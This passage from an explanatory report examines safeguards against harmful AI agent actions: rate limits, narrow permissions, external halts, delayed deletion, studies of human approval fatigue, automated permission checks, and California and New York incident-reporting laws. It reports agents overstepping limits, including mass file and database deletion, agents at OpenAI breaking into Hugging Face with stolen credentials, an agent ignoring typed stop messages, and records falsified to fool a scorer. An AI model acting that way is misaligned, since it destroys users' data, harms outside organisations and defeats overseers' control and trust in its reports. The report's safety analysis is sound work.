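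Nobody can draw up this table for real agents yet, because the sources behind the registry too rarely report what an incident cost. It would also help to know how many organisations each failure affected and whether it recurred after being fixed. If incidents per task fell while agents took on more important work, the case for gradual learning would be much stronger. A rise in the number of victims per incident would weaken that case.

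Investigators could also ask what kept each incident small. Railway's off-site copies saved PocketOS's data, and such copies would protect a larger customer equally well. The Hugging Face incident stayed small partly because the agents only simulated destructive commands. Nobody at Hugging Face had arranged that, and other agents might actually run them.

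## What limits the speed and extent of the damage?

Firms can keep an incident small by slowing an agent's harmful actions, narrowing its reach, responding faster or making the damage easier to undo.

### Slowing harmful actions

A rate limit caps how many actions of one kind an agent can take in a given time. Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. Under a limit of ten deletions a minute, it would have deleted only 100 in ten minutes, and its owner might have noticed by then. But legitimately deleting 5,000 old files under the same limit would take more than eight hours. A rate limit also wouldn't stop a single destructive command, like the one that removed PocketOS's database.

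A spending limit has to cap the total paid over a period as well as each payment. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated an attack that split a payment into small pieces. The attack succeeded every time when the rules covered only individual payments, and never when they also capped the total.

A developer can also release a new agent in stages. If a faulty update goes first to 1% of 10,000 firms, it can hurt only 100 of them at that stage. This slows the release, and rare failures may still get through. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, the developer needs about 30,000 tasks, and someone has to recognise the failure when it happens.

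### Narrowing an agent's reach

Narrow permissions limit the damage even if nobody predicts or notices the mistake. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, recommend choosing controls according to what an agent can do, such as run code or make payments, because many different tools give it the same ability. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores agents on 12 dimensions, including how far damage could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. One high score puts an agent in the top risk tier, even if its other 11 scores are low.

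The main drawback of restricting an agent is maintenance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but demanding, because each new ability has to be set up and any task that requires network access breaks the isolation. An agent with narrow permissions will also stop more often to ask for access.

Separate backups keep spare copies under an account the agent can't use. They use some storage and take time to test, but they don't slow the agent.

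### Stopping an agent sooner

Alerts help people notice a problem, naming someone with the authority to stop the agent makes the decision faster, and an automatic halt stops the agent without a human decision. The first two safeguards were weak at OpenAI, where on-call staff responding to an alert two weeks before the break-in advised that the test didn't need to stop.

People should be able to stop an agent from outside it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends shutdown controls that the agent cannot tamper with. Summer Yue's typed messages to OpenClaw were a poor substitute because they relied on the agent to obey them. The Singapore Consensus also describes an IBM framework that responds in proportion to the problem. It first slows the agent's tool calls, then cuts off sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down permanently only in critical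 cases.

False alarms are the main drawback of using a monitor to stop agents. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions, and a firm has 100 agents that each take 500 actions a day. The monitor would then raise 200 false alarms a day. If each takes five minutes to check, the firm needs about two full-time people to check them and restart the wrongly stopped agents.

### Making actions reversible

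Delayed deletion keeps deleted data recoverable for a grace period, such as 48 hours at Railway. This uses extra storage, and the delay is a problem when someone needs to erase data quickly, such as a password stored by mistake. A bank can similarly hold a payment for an hour, but the seller then has to wait for the money.

An agent may make hundreds of linked changes, which are hard to reverse one at a time. The Singapore report cites a Google Cloud proposal to bundle an agent's actions so that a person can undo them together.

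Nobody can undo a leak of private records. Safeguards against irreversible actions like this have to work beforehand, and the usual choice is an approval step.

### How carefully do people review agents' work?

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent while it ran.

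The developers also took shortcuts in their reviews. Many assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct if it passed the tests. They skimmed and tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The shortcuts are reasonable for the small tasks these developers mostly delegated, but riskier for long tasks, where an agent has more chances to depart from its plan.

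In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

People seem to supervise agents less carefully than they say they do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test for it, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

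The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these approval requests with an automated check. But even if people were three times as careful with their own files, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

Part of the problem is that the requests are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't give enough information, typically because it showed a command instead of what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

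People who do extra checks on an agent's work can still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes made errors the standard checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the error in only 28 of 71 cases. They did extra checks in 65 cases, but a check produced evidence that could reveal the error in only 35. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the error, participants still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

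Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The numbers are small, but the difference suggests that people supervising a mostly reliable agent get little practice at being suspicious.

### Why approval weakens as agents multiply

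A person who spends 30 seconds on each request can review 960 in an eight-hour day. That is enough for one agent that makes 200 requests a day. Twenty such agents make 4,000 requests, which leaves the reviewer about seven seconds for each. Faster agents also reduce the time available for each review, because they make more requests per hour.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that beyond some point, asking a person to review more of an agent's actions makes the agent less safe. Anthropic's results show how this could happen. Suppose an agent proposes 500 actions, five of them dangerous, and the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. A reviewer who sees all 500 will catch about 0.3 dangerous actions on average. A reviewer who sees only the 40 that look riskiest will catch about 0.7, if those 40 include four of the dangerous ones.

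Asking less therefore helps only if the firm asks about the right actions, and people disagree about which actions are the right ones. When reviewers labelled 125 actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

How much review a firm needs depends partly on which agent it uses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews over 10,000 tasks.

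Approving a whole plan may work better than approving each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual requests, which suggests that they think harder about plans. But an agent may not follow the plan, so software still needs to limit what it does.

Rules that users write in advance are less promising. In an experiment by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants' rules stopped fewer overreaching actions than case-by-case approval did, partly because most of the rules just told the agent to ask.

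### Can software do the approving?

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have by default used an automated check instead of asking the user each time. A separate model compares each potentially risky action with what the user asked for. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

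In Anthropic's experiment, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers. The testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

The check did less well on real cases. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In the cases it missed, the check usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

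An automated check misses the same things for every customer's agent, but it is still clearly better than relying on people who approve nearly everything.

### What developers must disclose

Booth reported that two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require disclosure only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is more complicated. Those figures define a "catastrophic risk", but developers of the most capable models must report four kinds of incident:

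- Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

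One injury can therefore be enough, and deception can count even if it harms nobody. But the deletions at Replit and PocketOS wouldn't qualify, and the Hugging Face attack probably wouldn't either. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but no injuries were reported. A lawyer could argue that falsifying records to fool the scorer was deception, but would also have to show that the deception revealed a higher risk of catastrophe.

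Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The reports are exempt from public records requests, though the state must produce an anonymised summary every year from 2027. Other companies may therefore learn too little from an incident to fix the same weakness in their own systems.

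The largest developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. But SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

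The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version shares some key definitions with California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident, according to the governor's press release (summarised in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). The limit is 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

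Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the act, said on X that the version the legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told Booth that under the two laws "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported".

If the reporting threshold were low enough to include every attempt to leave a sandbox, regulators could receive tens of thousands of reports and miss the important ones, much as Knight Capital's staff ignored automated emails. A sensible middle course would be to require a report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, regardless of the damage.

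### Rules in Europe and Singapore

The TrustX framework points out that the European Union wrote its AI Act before agents were common. The act therefore deals with them mainly through general rules. The Singapore report explains that Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to let people interrupt them with a "stop" button and override or reverse their output. Many ordinary coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk category.

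Singapore has written a non-binding framework specifically for agents. It recommends that organisations require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set. This fits the evidence on fatigue better than requiring approval for everything. In a case study of OpenClaw, the Singaporean authorities also recommend running emergency switches on a system that the agent can't tamper with.

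### Who pays for the damage?

The law on agents' mistakes is still unsettled. In an early decision in 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the same argument would probably fail for a firm that uses an agent. But the decision doesn't settle how to divide a loss like PocketOS's, to which four companies contributed. The RAISE Act won't help victims directly either, because it gives them no right to sue, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

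Insurance could spread the cost of accidents and reward precautions, for example through lower premiums for firms with separate backups. But methods for pricing agents' failures and assigning responsibility are "still nascent", according to the Singapore report. Pricing is difficult partly because incident reports rarely include the cost of the damage.

Losses are also harder to insure when many firms use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000. It can expect to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $14 million. If every firm relies on the same model and they all fail together, it will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of 100. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far larger reserves, so it would have to charge more or exclude such failures.

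### Which measures would have worked, and which will last?

| Measure | Incident it would probably have stopped or limited | Incident where it would have helped little | Pressure to weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | The 48,218 deleted files | PocketOS, where one command did the damage | High, if it slows ordinary work |
| Narrow permissions | Replit and PocketOS | Hugging Face, where agents used stolen credentials and unknown flaws | High, because a restricted agent can do less |
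| Quick or automatic halt | Hugging Face | PocketOS | Moderate, because false alarms interrupt work |
| Delayed deletion | PocketOS | The copying of Hugging Face's private data | Low, because it is cheap and customers want it |
| Approval step that software enforces | Yue's emails | PocketOS, if the user approved out of habit | High, because people have to wait |

These are judgements, but they show why a firm needs several measures. For example, only two of the five would probably have saved PocketOS's database.

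Competition puts the most pressure on safeguards that users notice every day. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise customers who use the automated check complete about 25% more pull requests. Those customers may have been more productive anyway, but competitors that still require approval for every action will find the figure hard to ignore. In this case, commercial pressure helped replace a weak safeguard with one that performed better in tests.

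Commercial pressure does much less for safeguards that protect outsiders, such as monitoring a developer's internal tests, so those depend more on the law.
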